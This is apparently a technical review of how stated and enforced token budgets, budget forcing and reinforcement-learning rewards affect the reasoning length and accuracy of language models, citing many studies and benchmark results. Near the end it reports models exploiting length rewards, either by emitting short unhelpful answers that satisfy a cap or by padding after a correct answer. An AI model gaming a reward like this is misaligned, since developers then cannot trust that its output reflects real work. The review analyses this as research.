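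Loops probably explain part of this failure. Of the runs that reached the token cap without an answer, 94 per cent contained a long repeated passage. A budget stated at the start of the text is unlikely to stop a model that is already repeating itself.

Prompts that didn't specify a number of tokens sometimes worked better. One told the models not to reason step by step and to briefly consider the inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices. This prompt cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that exhausted the cap from 21.4 to 3.6 per cent, with similar accuracy. But Qwen3-32B, which rarely exhausted the cap anyway, lost 17 to 19 percentage points of accuracy with this prompt and another that asked for brevity, while the 8,000-token request largely preserved its accuracy.

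### Token-budget-aware prompting

If a stated budget can shorten a model's output without making it less accurate, it saves money. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, built a method called TALE on this idea. It has two steps:

1. The model reads the question and estimates the minimum number of tokens needed for a complete and accurate response.
2. The prompt then repeats the question and adds "Let's think step by step and use less than N tokens", where N is the estimate.

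In one example, the question is how long a ship takes to sail back at 30 miles per hour after travelling out for three hours at 50. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, estimated that it would need 26 tokens. Given that budget, it answered correctly in 68 tokens, whereas it used 271 without a budget.

The method cut GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 tokens to 149 across six sets of mathematics questions, while accuracy fell from 83.8 to 81.0 per cent. The results varied by question set and model. In the table, MathBench-College is a set of college-level mathematics questions, and Yi-lightning is a model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

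| Model | Questions | Tokens without budget | Tokens with budget | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 318 | 77 | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MathBench-College | 676 | 260 | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | MathBench-College | 602 | 182 | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Yi-lightning | MathBench-College | 998 | 374 | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| o3-mini | MathBench-College | 1,164 | 678 | 97.3% | 96.7% |

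Of the models tested, only o3-mini is a reasoning model. Its output fell by 42 per cent, a smaller drop than in the non-reasoning models, and its accuracy barely changed.

The number may not have caused these savings. The prompt without a budget told the models to think step by step, which encourages long answers. When Han and colleagues asked o3-mini to answer directly, it used 602 tokens and got 96.0 per cent right, so this shortened its output even more than the budget did. A prompt that asked for a short answer without giving a number would have shown how much of the savings came from the number itself.

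Han and colleagues found some evidence that the size of the stated budget matters. When they doubled the estimated budgets in a separate test, average output rose from 211 to 280 tokens, a budget response of 0.41. Accuracy rose from 67.3 to 72.7 per cent, so the extra tokens seem to have been useful. But the estimates were low to begin with, so the result only shows what happens when a tight budget is loosened.

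### The smallest workable budget and the rebound

Han and colleagues also searched for the best budget for each question. They let the model answer without a budget, counted the tokens, and then kept halving the budget while the answer stayed correct and the output got shorter. The search needs the correct answer, so it can't be used on new questions, but it shows how far the reasoning can be compressed. It also assumes that if a model fails at some budget, it will fail at every smaller one. In a sample from GSM8K, 90.9 per cent of questions fitted this assumption.

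The second condition, that the output must keep getting shorter, is there because very small budgets sometimes made it longer. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o-mini wrote 258 tokens without a budget, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity". They attribute it to the model ignoring a limit it can't meet and going back to reasoning at greater length. They show similar rebounds for individual college-level questions with GPT-4o-mini and Yi-lightning.

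The evidence for a general rebound is weaker than these examples suggest. In another test, Han and colleagues ran a set of questions with token budgets set at different fractions of the output length without a budget, and averaged the results.

| Budget as a share of the unbudgeted length | Mean output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 222.7 | 69.2% |
| 1/16 | 222.4 | 75.8% |
| 1/4 | 244.6 | 75.8% |
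| 1 | 653.5 | 76.9% |

As the budget shrank, the average output levelled off at about 220 tokens and did not rebound at the smallest budget. The budget response is 0.71 between a quarter of the original length and the full length, 0.07 between a sixteenth and a quarter, and practically zero below that. Outputs may still rebound on some questions and shorten on others, which would cancel out in the average. But any uneven curve for a single question has a lowest point with higher values on either side, so a few such curves don't show that impossible budgets generally make outputs longer.

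The later experiments on reasoning models didn't reproduce the rebound either, although none was designed to test for it. On AIME, R1 wrote less with a budget of 1,000 tokens, which was far too small, than with 2,000. The two Qwen3 models wrote least at their smallest budget, though they exceeded it by more than half. OpenReason-7B did get worse when given a limit of 8,000 tokens, but every prompt that tried to steer its reasoning made it exhaust the cap more often, even one that only asked it to plan first, so its problem seems to be with additional instructions in general. The rebound is therefore best treated as an observation by Han and colleagues on particular questions with two ordinary models.

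### Budgets set through Google's interface

Google lets developers set a thinking budget for each request to its Gemini 2.5 models. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) varied this budget for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a search task. The model received a long transcript of US congressional proceedings and had to return the start and end times of a given quotation. With budgets from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, it used roughly 600 to 850 tokens. Even if it used 600 at the smallest budget and 850 at the largest, the response would be ln(850 / 600) / ln(20), or about 0.12. Utilization at the largest budget was 3 to 4 per cent.

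With the hardest arrangement of the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from about 37 per cent to between 72 and 77 per cent. Across McCammon's wider tests, when the quotation came before the transcript, the typical amount of thinking grew by about 100 tokens for each additional sentence in the quotation. When the quotation came after the transcript, models used more thinking tokens, and the number hardly depended on the quotation's length. These results come from one independent researcher and one kind of task, but in them the arrangement of the prompt affected the thinking more than a twentyfold increase in the budget did.

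A study of video description seems to show the opposite. In *Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026), Sharma, Nagaonkar and colleagues at the video company VideoDB had Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash Lite describe scenes from about 100 hours of video. They kept the prompts identical and varied only the model and its thinking budget.

| Model | Thinking budget | Mean thinking tokens | Utilization |
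|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 128 | 105 | 82% |
| Flash | No limit | 1,021 | – |
| Flash Lite | 512 | 366 | 71% |
| Flash Lite | 1,024 | 718 | 70% |

When Flash Lite's token budget doubled, it used almost twice as many thinking tokens. Its budget response was 0.97, and the share of the budget it used stayed nearly constant, as Parkinson's law predicts.

However, these budgets are small. Flash used 1,021 tokens per scene when it had no limit, so a budget of 128 was far below what it would have used. Sharma and colleagues did not run Flash Lite without a limit, but if it would have used a similar number, both of its budgets were too small for many scenes. McCammon's budgets all exceeded what the model used. The two studies are compatible if a small budget shortens the thinking and a large one doesn't lengthen it. Running Flash Lite on the same scenes with budgets of 4,000 and 16,000 would test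 this.

More importantly, we don't know whether the models could read the budget. Neither study reports this, and Google does not seem to have documented whether the number enters the model's input or only controls the software around it. McCammon's result is strong evidence against Parkinson's law for this task if the model can read the budget, but no evidence either way if only the software uses it.

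The Flash Lite figures are weak evidence on this point. Suppose the software only stopped the thinking at the limit. Raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens could then add at most 512 tokens to a run, and only to runs that were still going at 512. The average rose by 352 tokens, so at least 352 / 512 of the runs, or 69 per cent, must have reached the lower limit. Those runs alone contribute 352 tokens to the average of 366 recorded at that limit, which leaves 14 tokens of the average for the other 31 per cent of runs, or about 45 tokens each.

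The setting probably influences how much Flash Lite thinks before it reaches the limit, perhaps because the model receives the number in some form. If it only truncated thinking, the model must have done almost no thinking on nearly a third of the scenes and gone past 512 tokens on all the others. That seems less likely, though it could happen if the model often skips thinking altogether, and the two averages also come from slightly different numbers of scenes.

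In the video study, more thinking brought little benefit once the budget was above a few hundred tokens. Sharma and colleagues scored how well the final description agreed with the preceding thinking, from 0 to 1. Flash scored 0.830 with a budget of 128 tokens and 0.957 without a limit, while Flash Lite scored 0.942 with 512 tokens and 0.959 with 1,024. The score measures consistency, so a description can score well and still be wrong about the scene.

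Researchers have also had trouble controlling and measuring how much Claude models think. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on real software problems with thinking budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and found diminishing returns above 16,000. According to the paper, the setting could not precisely control the length of the thinking, and the service returned only a summary of it. The researchers could therefore plot the success rate against the requested budget, but not against the actual amount of thinking.

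### Can models count their own tokens?

A model told to use 2,000 tokens needs to know roughly how many it has written. Ordinary text contains no running total, although some agent systems insert a countdown. Language models generally receive information about each token's position, so they should be able to keep a rough count, but a model is unlikely to learn to use this information if its training never rewards keeping to a length. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that R1 is neither able nor trained to monitor the length of its reasoning.

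In one example, a small model trained to keep to token budgets wrote that it had stayed within 300 tokens. This is weak evidence that the model counts tokens, because it could have learned to write answers of about the right length and, separately, to add a sentence saying that it stayed within the budget.

The ship example suggests that ordinary models are also poor at relating a number of tokens to a length of text. GPT-4o-mini estimated that a complete answer needed at least 26 tokens, which is enough for about one sentence, and then wrote 68. In Han and colleagues' averaged results, budgets of 1/32, 1/16 and 1/4 of the original length all led to outputs of between 222 and 245 tokens. Any small budget seems to have made the outputs short, whatever its exact size. By Han and colleagues' measure, 60.6 per cent of the estimated budgets fell within the range that gave the shortest outputs,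 but an estimate can do that without being an accurate count.

Poor counting can explain why a model misses its budget by 30 or 50 per cent, but it explains R1's behaviour less well. R1 didn't need an exact count to think much less when asked for 1,000 tokens than when asked for 32,000, yet the difference was only about 26 per cent. The requested number seems to have had little influence on the model, and a better sense of length would not by itself have changed that.

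Even if R1's output had grown with the budget, that alone would not have confirmed Parkinson's law, because a large budget may also act as a cue that the problem is hard or that the user wants a long answer. A convincing experiment would need generous ceilings, a fixed hidden cap, and a comparison prompt that encourages thorough work without giving a number.

The test that gave R1 a ceiling in the prompt meets several of these conditions, and R1's output didn't expand. But R1 dates from January 2025, and the two later experiments on open models used either budgets of at most 1,024 tokens or a single budget of 8,000. No published test appears to give the large commercial models of 2026 a range of generous ceilings in the prompt and measure how much they think on the same problems. Some developers now train models to respond to budgets, so R1's lack of response to the number may not carry over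 to them.

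## Experiments that force reasoning to stop early or run on

DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the length of its reasoning when told its budget, so telling it a budget can't show whether longer or shorter reasoning would have given better answers. Budget forcing can show this because software sets the length, but for the same reason it can't test Parkinson's law. If software keeps a model thinking until it has written 8,000 tokens, the experimenter chose that length, and full use of the budget is no evidence that the model tends to fill it.

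*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested six small models on choosing bids in an auction, forcing them to use exactly 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 reasoning tokens. It describes forcing as "a measurement device" and treats the unforced run, in which the model stops by itself, as the one that matters in practice. Forcing measures whether extra tokens help. If accuracy rises with the forced length, a model could make good use of a larger allowance, and if accuracy stays level, the extra text is padding.

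### Budget forcing in s1

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *s1*, and first trained a reasoning model to apply it to. They collected 59,029 questions and removed those that were badly formatted or that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they sampled 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model had written a chain of reasoning for each question. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of these solutions correct, but the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the reasoning process. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary Alibaba model, on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips and produced s1-32B.

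Budget forcing shortens thinking by inserting the end-of-thinking marker, and lengthens it by blocking the marker and adding "Wait". In s1, the software sometimes also adds "Final Answer:" after a forced end, and it can add "Wait" again each time the model is about to stop thinking.

In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question and counts three.

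Lengthening the thinking in this way raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Accuracy also rose from 92.6 to 93.0 per cent on MATH500 and from 56.6 to 59.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. But the software also ended any thinking that reached about 30,000 tokens, so that a model stuck in a loop would at least give its best guess. This forced end accounts for all of the gain on MATH500 and a third of the gain on GPQA-Diamond.

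Adding a word matters too. Blocking the marker twice without adding anything left AIME accuracy at 50.0 per cent and lowered accuracy on MATH500 and GPQA. With "Hmm", the model scored the same as with "Wait" on MATH500 and GPQA and solved one fewer AIME problem, which is too small a difference to show that "Wait" works better.

Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the stop two, four and six times, and accuracy had flattened out by the sixth. They warn that blocking it too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The 56.7 per cent result used an average of 7,320 thinking tokens, compared with 6,109 in a run where the model stopped by itself. If the two figures are comparable, the repeated interventions added only about 1,200 tokens. After each "Wait", the model seems to have checked its work briefly and tried to stop again, although it had room for thousands more tokens. These attempts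 to stop, rather than the forced length, are slight evidence against the claim that the model uses whatever budget it is given.

### Stating a limit compared with enforcing it

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried telling the model its limit. For this test they retrained it on examples that each stated a limit, set by rounding the length of the reasoning up to the next power of two. Reasoning of 1,500 tokens, for instance, came with the instruction to think for up to 2,048 tokens. They then tested the model on AIME 2024, first letting it stop by itself and then forcing the thinking to end at the stated limit.

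| Limit in the prompt | Thinking tokens, unforced | Accuracy, unforced | Thinking tokens, forced end | Accuracy, forced end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

Without forcing, the budget response from the smallest limit to the largest is about −0.02, so even training on stated limits did not make this model follow them. With forcing, the response appears to be 0.66, but this is entirely due to truncation.

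The paper counts a control as successful in a test if the average length of the model's thinking stays within the limit. By this measure, forcing succeeded in every test, and stating the limit succeeded in 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure overstates the effect of stating the limit, because the model passed only at the two largest limits, and its thinking was already shorter than those.

Other instructions worked little better. A similarly trained model used 7,252 thinking tokens when asked for 16 reasoning steps and 7,551 when asked for 256. When the software enforced the number of steps, the model partly compensated for a lower limit by writing longer steps, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 and 56 with a limit of 256. A prompt to think for a long time lengthened the thinking from 6,109 tokens to 9,651, but a prompt to think only briefly also lengthened it, to 8,033. Both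 prompts lowered accuracy.

With these controls, models solved at most 40 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 56.7 per cent with budget forcing. But the models given token and step limits had learned from altered examples, which may have made them worse at mathematics, so the difference may not come from the controls alone.

The table also shows that the model solved one problem when the software stopped its thinking at 1,024 tokens, compared with eight when the thinking ran on. When stopped at 2,048 tokens, the model solved nine, as many as when it ran on to an average of 7,158. The last 5,000 or so tokens therefore brought no visible benefit, although a modest benefit could easily go undetected with only 30 problems.

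### "Wait" in other models

Later experiments mostly found less benefit from forcing models to reason longer. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tested this on models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, adding "Wait" up to 20 times. It averaged 128 attempts per problem, so its results are much less affected by chance than those of s1. The outputs got longer, but accuracy was almost always lower than with normal sampling. The paper's explanation is that these models already check their work and backtrack, so prompting them to do so again makes them reconsider correct answers.

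*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) prevented models from stopping before they had used a set token budget. Accuracy hardly changed for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and sometimes fell for a 70-billion-parameter one. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), repeated requests to continue modestly improved a small Qwen3 model's performance in mathematics but lowered its score on FrontierScience, a set of science questions. After the first few requests, the model rarely changed its answer. The paper suggests that adding "Wait" after a final answer produces unnatural text because training data rarely contains anything like it.

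Zavidnyi and colleagues found that adding "Wait" to the reasoning of a model trained under a fixed budget of 4,000 tokens made it write more without restoring the usual gains from longer thinking. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul re-examined the technique and asked whether it carries over to other model families, models without reasoning training and other keywords. They describe cases where forcing a model to continue helps and cases where it doesn't.

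Differences in training may explain these mixed results. s1-32B had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, so it may have stopped before checking its work properly, whereas the R1-based models had learned from far more. If so, the seven-point gain in s1 reflects that model's limited training and doesn't show that extra tokens help reasoning models in general.

In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues tested budgets of up to 24,000 tokens on AIME. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 46.7 per cent with a budget of 2,000 to 73.3 per cent with 20,000, then fell to 66.7 per cent with 24,000, a drop of only two problems. A model of similar size trained on R1's outputs peaked at 53.3 per cent with 10,000 tokens and fell to 40.0 per cent with 24,000.

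The rise may have little to do with "Wait", because the low scores at small budgets probably came from a maximum that cut the reasoning off. The paper introduces the thinking budget as a maximum but later describes it as a minimum, which the software enforces by adding "Wait" if the model stops too soon. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that a Qwen model of the same size averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME 2025 under a cap of 8,192, so very few of its runs can have ended before 4,000. A minimum of 2,000 or 4,000 tokens would therefore have changed almost nothing, and accuracy at those settings should have been close to the model's normal level, but it was low.

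Iacobacci and colleagues make a more useful comparison between two ways of using the same 24,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B could think once with the whole budget, or make three separate attempts of 6,000 tokens each and combine them in a fourth 6,000-token call. The combined attempts scored 80.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 73.3 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 66.7 and 60.0 for the single long run. The R1-based model scored the same either way. For Qwen3-8B, at least, using extra tokens for separate attempts improved accuracy more than using them to extend a single attempt.

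### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) looks for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Some of its tasks surround a simple counting question with irrelevant details, and Claude models became more distracted by the details as they reasoned longer.

The pattern differs by model and difficulty. The study also used Zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid by working through a list of clues. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better with longer reasoning, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 showed no consistent trend. Some OpenAI and open models did worse with longer reasoning on small grids but better on the largest (8×8). Extra reasoning plausibly helps on large grids because they have more combinations to rule out.

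The models in these puzzle experiments chose how long to reason, so the results may partly reflect the tendency, noted earlier, for wrong runs to be longer. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same tendency in s1-32B. They resampled each of its answers until it was shorter than a given limit, which took an average of 655 tries per question at the tightest limit of 3,500 tokens. Accuracy was higher at tight limits than at loose ones. In the short runs, the model had tended to find the right approach immediately, while the long runs contained mistakes and backtracking that stopping early would not have fixed.

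Gema and colleagues address this with a second set-up, in which they ask the model for different amounts of reasoning, and they again report inverse scaling. In a third set-up, they tell the model not to use all of its thinking budget.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall without any change in the quality of the reasoning. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* found this rise and fall across several models and benchmarks, and explains it by the greater variety of answers that extra thinking produces. As a simple illustration, suppose a model's answers follow a bell curve centred one unit away from the correct answer, and that more thinking only makes the curve wider. If s is the standard deviation, the height of the curve at the correct answer is

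f(s) = exp(−1 / (2s²)) / (s√(2π))

This comes to 0.11 when s is 0.5, 0.24 when s is 1, and 0.18 when s is 2. As the spread widens, a correct answer becomes more likely and then less likely, although the centre never moves. So an early gain from forced thinking doesn't always mean the reasoning has improved. The raspberry example is different because the model found a specific error.

The largest reported gain from shortening reasoning comes from a study of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on HiToM, a set of stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep. Qwen3-8B scored 0.558 with thinking off and 0.481 with thinking on. Stopping its thinking after at most 1,500 tokens and forcing an answer raised the score to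 0.706. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest.

Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning hurts performance on complex social questions, but they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. A model still thinking at that point would have given no answer, whereas forcing it to stop thinking at 1,500 tokens left room for one. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. At four to five characters per token, that is roughly 2,000 tokens, about where the limit would have cut the responses off. Many of these failures may be unfinished answers, and the same could be true of o3 at high effort if the limit applied to it.

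The comparison with thinking switched off is less affected by this problem. Qwen3-8B scored 0.706 with up to 1,500 tokens of thinking and 0.558 with none, which suggests that thinking helped considerably. We won't know whether more thinking would have hurt until someone repeats the test with a much higher output limit.

### Cutting reasoning off at different lengths

Cutting reasoning short can lower accuracy either because the model has no tokens left to write its answer or because it has not yet worked the answer out. These problems need different remedies, and only the second shows that the missing reasoning was useful.

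Nie and colleagues describe accuracy under a cap with a simple formula. If F is the share of runs that finish within the cap, a the accuracy of those runs and c the accuracy of the runs that the cap cuts off, then

accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × c

Qwen3-8B, capped at 512 tokens on GSM8K, finished 37.4 per cent of its runs, and 99.0 per cent of those were correct. Of the unfinished runs, 31.8 per cent were correct, even though the researchers searched the text for a usable number. Weighting the two accuracies by their shares of the runs gives 56.9 per cent, which matches the observed overall accuracy.

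The unfinished runs might not have reached 99 per cent with more room, because easy questions finish first, which makes the finished runs a favourable sample. The accuracy gap between finished and unfinished runs is even larger on hard problems. Oladri, Jawahar and Mohamed (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. Of the 62 per cent of runs that finished within the budget, 90.3 per cent were correct, compared with 6.6 per cent of the rest. Some of the unfinished runs probably needed more tokens, while others may have been in loops that no budget would have ended.

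Nie and colleagues tested how much of the loss came from missing answers by letting the model read its unfinished thinking and answer in a separate pass with its own budget. They compared this on MATH-500 with a system in which thinking and answer shared one cap. With 2,048 thinking tokens, 91.2 per cent of the thinking runs were cut off, and the separate pass raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. With 4,096 tokens, 55.3 per cent were cut off, and the gain was 2.2 points.

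On the hardest problem sets, making a model answer when its reasoning is cut off recovers little of the lost accuracy. As described earlier, Qwen3.5-4B gained far more on AIME from a higher token cap than from being made to answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports especially severe losses on AIME 2025, where a trillion-parameter Kimi model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model solved no problems. Both averaged 2,048 tokens, which suggests that a cap of that size cut off every run.

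### Whether the tokens beyond the cap were wasted

The model does worse on AIME when a cap forces it to stop early, so much of the thinking it would otherwise do past that point contributes to its answers.

But a loss of accuracy under a cap shows only that the model had not yet reached its answer, and shorter reasoning might have reached it in time. In Nie and colleagues' GSM8K results, raising the cap from 512 to 2,048 tokens added only 284 tokens to the average run, yet accuracy rose from 56.9 per cent to about the 93 per cent that the same model scored with thinking off. With thinking off, the model needed only about 150 tokens in total, so the questions didn't require long reasoning. Once the model had started reasoning at length, however, stopping it partway greatly reduced its accuracy.

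Retraining offers further evidence that shorter routes to an answer exist. The method in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* cut the average output of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6,252 tokens to 1,476 over four sets of mathematics problems, while accuracy rose from 61.9 to 62.7 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the case, because the test's 8,192-token cap must have cut off many of the original model's AIME runs and lowered its score. Retraining also gave the model practice on 40,000 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, where truncation mattered less, average output fell from 4,412 tokens to 1,008 and accuracy fell from 89.2 to 88.6 per cent. Cutting the original model off after 1,000 tokens would probably have lowered its accuracy far more, because its reasoning was not organised to finish by then.

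In *Wait, We Don’t Need to “Wait”! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues reversed the s1 intervention by preventing models from generating words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which required no retraining. The largest reductions in reasoning length ranged from 27 to 51 per cent, depending on the model series. Performance did not fall, so some of the self-checking that these words introduce was evidently unnecessary.

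The later checks may be mostly unnecessary. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* examines four uses of "Wait" in one run. The first two, at tokens 54 and 103, corrected a misreading and a small error. The others, at tokens 575 and 1,273, came when the model's reasoning was confused or cast doubt on a step it had already confirmed, and the last one led to about 700 wasted tokens. A single run can't establish a general pattern, but this one fits the early gains and later plateau in s1.

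Saving the wasted tokens would require knowing in advance which questions need thinking. Nie and colleagues tried to approximate this on GSM8K. Their system first answers without thinking under a cap of 256 tokens and accepts the answer if the model finishes, which happened on 88.8 per cent of questions. It sends the rest to a thinking run of 512 tokens with a separate answer pass, and repeats this if the answers disagree. The system got 90.9 per cent right with an average of 287.5 tokens. Leaving thinking off and raising the cap to 512 did better with fewer tokens, getting 93.1 per cent right with 152. On the harder MATH-500, a single-round version of the system with up to 4,096 thinking tokens scored 74.0 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for answers without thinking under a cap of 2,048.

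## How training decides when a model stops

A stated budget barely changed how much DeepSeek-R1 wrote, and R1's training had never rewarded it for keeping to one. Training adjusts how probable the end-of-thinking marker is at each point in the text, so it also shapes how long a model reasons without a stated budget. The training reward should therefore help explain why models write as much as they do, and whether a different reward would make them fill a budget.

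### Rewards for correct answers

Reasoning models acquire much of their ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many questions and training makes its successful attempts more probable. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answers. The model makes several attempts at a question, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

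advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token in an attempt, including the one that ended it, more probable if the attempt has a positive advantage and less probable if the advantage is negative.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Length doesn't enter into the calculation, so a correct attempt of 300 tokens gets the same advantage as a correct attempt of 30,000. Developers cap the length of practice attempts, and an attempt that the cap cuts off before its answer gets a reward of zero, but length below the cap doesn't affect the reward.

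If longer attempts are correct slightly more often, training will lengthen the model's thinking. The lack of a length penalty doesn't cause this by itself, but without a penalty, the reward doesn't favor shorter thinking once further checking stops helping.

### The length bias

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer responses as its training went on. Researchers often interpret this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that part of it may come from a detail of GRPO. Before averaging over the group, the algorithm divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's own length, so that

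push on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the attempt

If two wrong attempts each carry a penalty of 1, divided evenly among their tokens, each token receives a penalty of 0.001 in a 1,000-token attempt and 0.0001 in a 10,000-token attempt. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer attempt, including the one at which it stopped, a tenth as strongly. Over many rounds, the model's wrong answers should get longer.

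For correct attempts, the division has the opposite effect. A reward of 1 becomes 0.001 per token in the short attempt and 0.0001 in the long one, so training favours short correct attempts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that training only on correct attempts should therefore shorten a model's outputs, while training only on wrong ones should lengthen them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested part of this with a simpler training method that has the same bias. A model trained on both correct and wrong attempts wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct attempts.

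So the overall effect depends on how often the model is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a bias towards longer responses on hard questions when training models that also take images as input. The bias lasts until the model can solve most of those questions.

The problem also affects implementations of PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source ones and found the same division in all of them, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every piece of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

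Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the attempt's length. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on competition mathematics with each algorithm, its responses grew longer as the reward rose. With the original GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this late growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on test questions.

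The bias can't fully explain the increase in length, because lengths also rose without it. Longer reasoning probably helped this model find correct answers while the reward was rising quickly, but the later growth looks more like an artefact.

Later algorithms differ in how they handle this bias. DAPO gives every token across all attempts equal weight, so the penalty per token no longer shrinks as a wrong answer gets longer. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial remedies. GSPO, a newer algorithm, kept the bias. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias matters little in GRPO because the effects of correct and incorrect attempts roughly balance, but it is more pronounced in GSPO, which leaves far more tokens out of each update. The claim about GRPO is hard to reconcile with the difference Liu and colleagues measured between their two versions.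 The balance may depend on the training questions, since a model that fails most of them has many more wrong attempts than correct ones to learn from.

None of these algorithms includes a token budget in the model's input. The length bias can produce a model that writes very long outputs regardless of its budget, as the fixed-habit account describes.

### Paying for a cap and paying for a target

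Developers can train a model to respond to a stated budget by making the reward depend on length. Marjanović and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in a small experiment and got sharply different results.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained on text, to play CountDown. In this puzzle, the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 2, 3, 4 and 5 make 15 as (4 × 3) + 5 − 2. The prompt stated a thinking budget, and the model was rewarded for the right format, a correct answer and length. The length reward came in two versions.

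- The cap reward paid out if the response was shorter than the budget.
- The target reward paid out if the response was within 100 tokens of the budget, on either side.

The length part had a weight of 1. For comparison, the researchers also trained one model with R1's original reward and another whose prompt stated the budget but whose reward ignored it. Training lasted 900 steps, or 1,300 for the target reward. The researchers narrowed the target reward's tolerance from 600 tokens to 100 over the first 1,000 steps so that the model could learn the puzzle before it had to hit the budget precisely.

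Only the target reward made the model stay close to its budget; stating the budget in the prompt without rewarding adherence did not. The cap reward produced very short responses, which Marjanović and colleagues call "technically within budget, but unhelpful".

The paper doesn't explain why the cap reward shortened the responses so much, but the scoring suggests a reason. A very short response earns the length reward under any budget, while a longer one risks losing it. The length reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the model can earn it with a quick wrong guess.

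The target reward has a different flaw, which is that it encourages padding. Suppose the model can solve a puzzle in 80 tokens and its budget is 300. Leaving aside the format reward, which depends on neither correctness nor length, it can earn one point for a correct answer and one for length. With the cap reward, the 80-token solution earns both points. With the target reward, it earns only one, because it is 220 tokens short of the budget. To earn the other point, the model has to write at least 121 more tokens, although it has already solved the puzzle.

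The paper's sample output shows what this can look like. The model had to make 18 from 73, 91 and 36 with a budget of about 300 tokens. Its first attempt, (73 − 91) + 36, was correct, but the model miscalculated it as 28. On its third attempt it found (36 + 73) − 91 = 18, then worked through the same sum three more times. Roughly two thirds of the text comes after the correct answer. The reward did favor this repetition, but one example can't prove that the reward caused it, because reasoning models often recheck their answers without any such reward.

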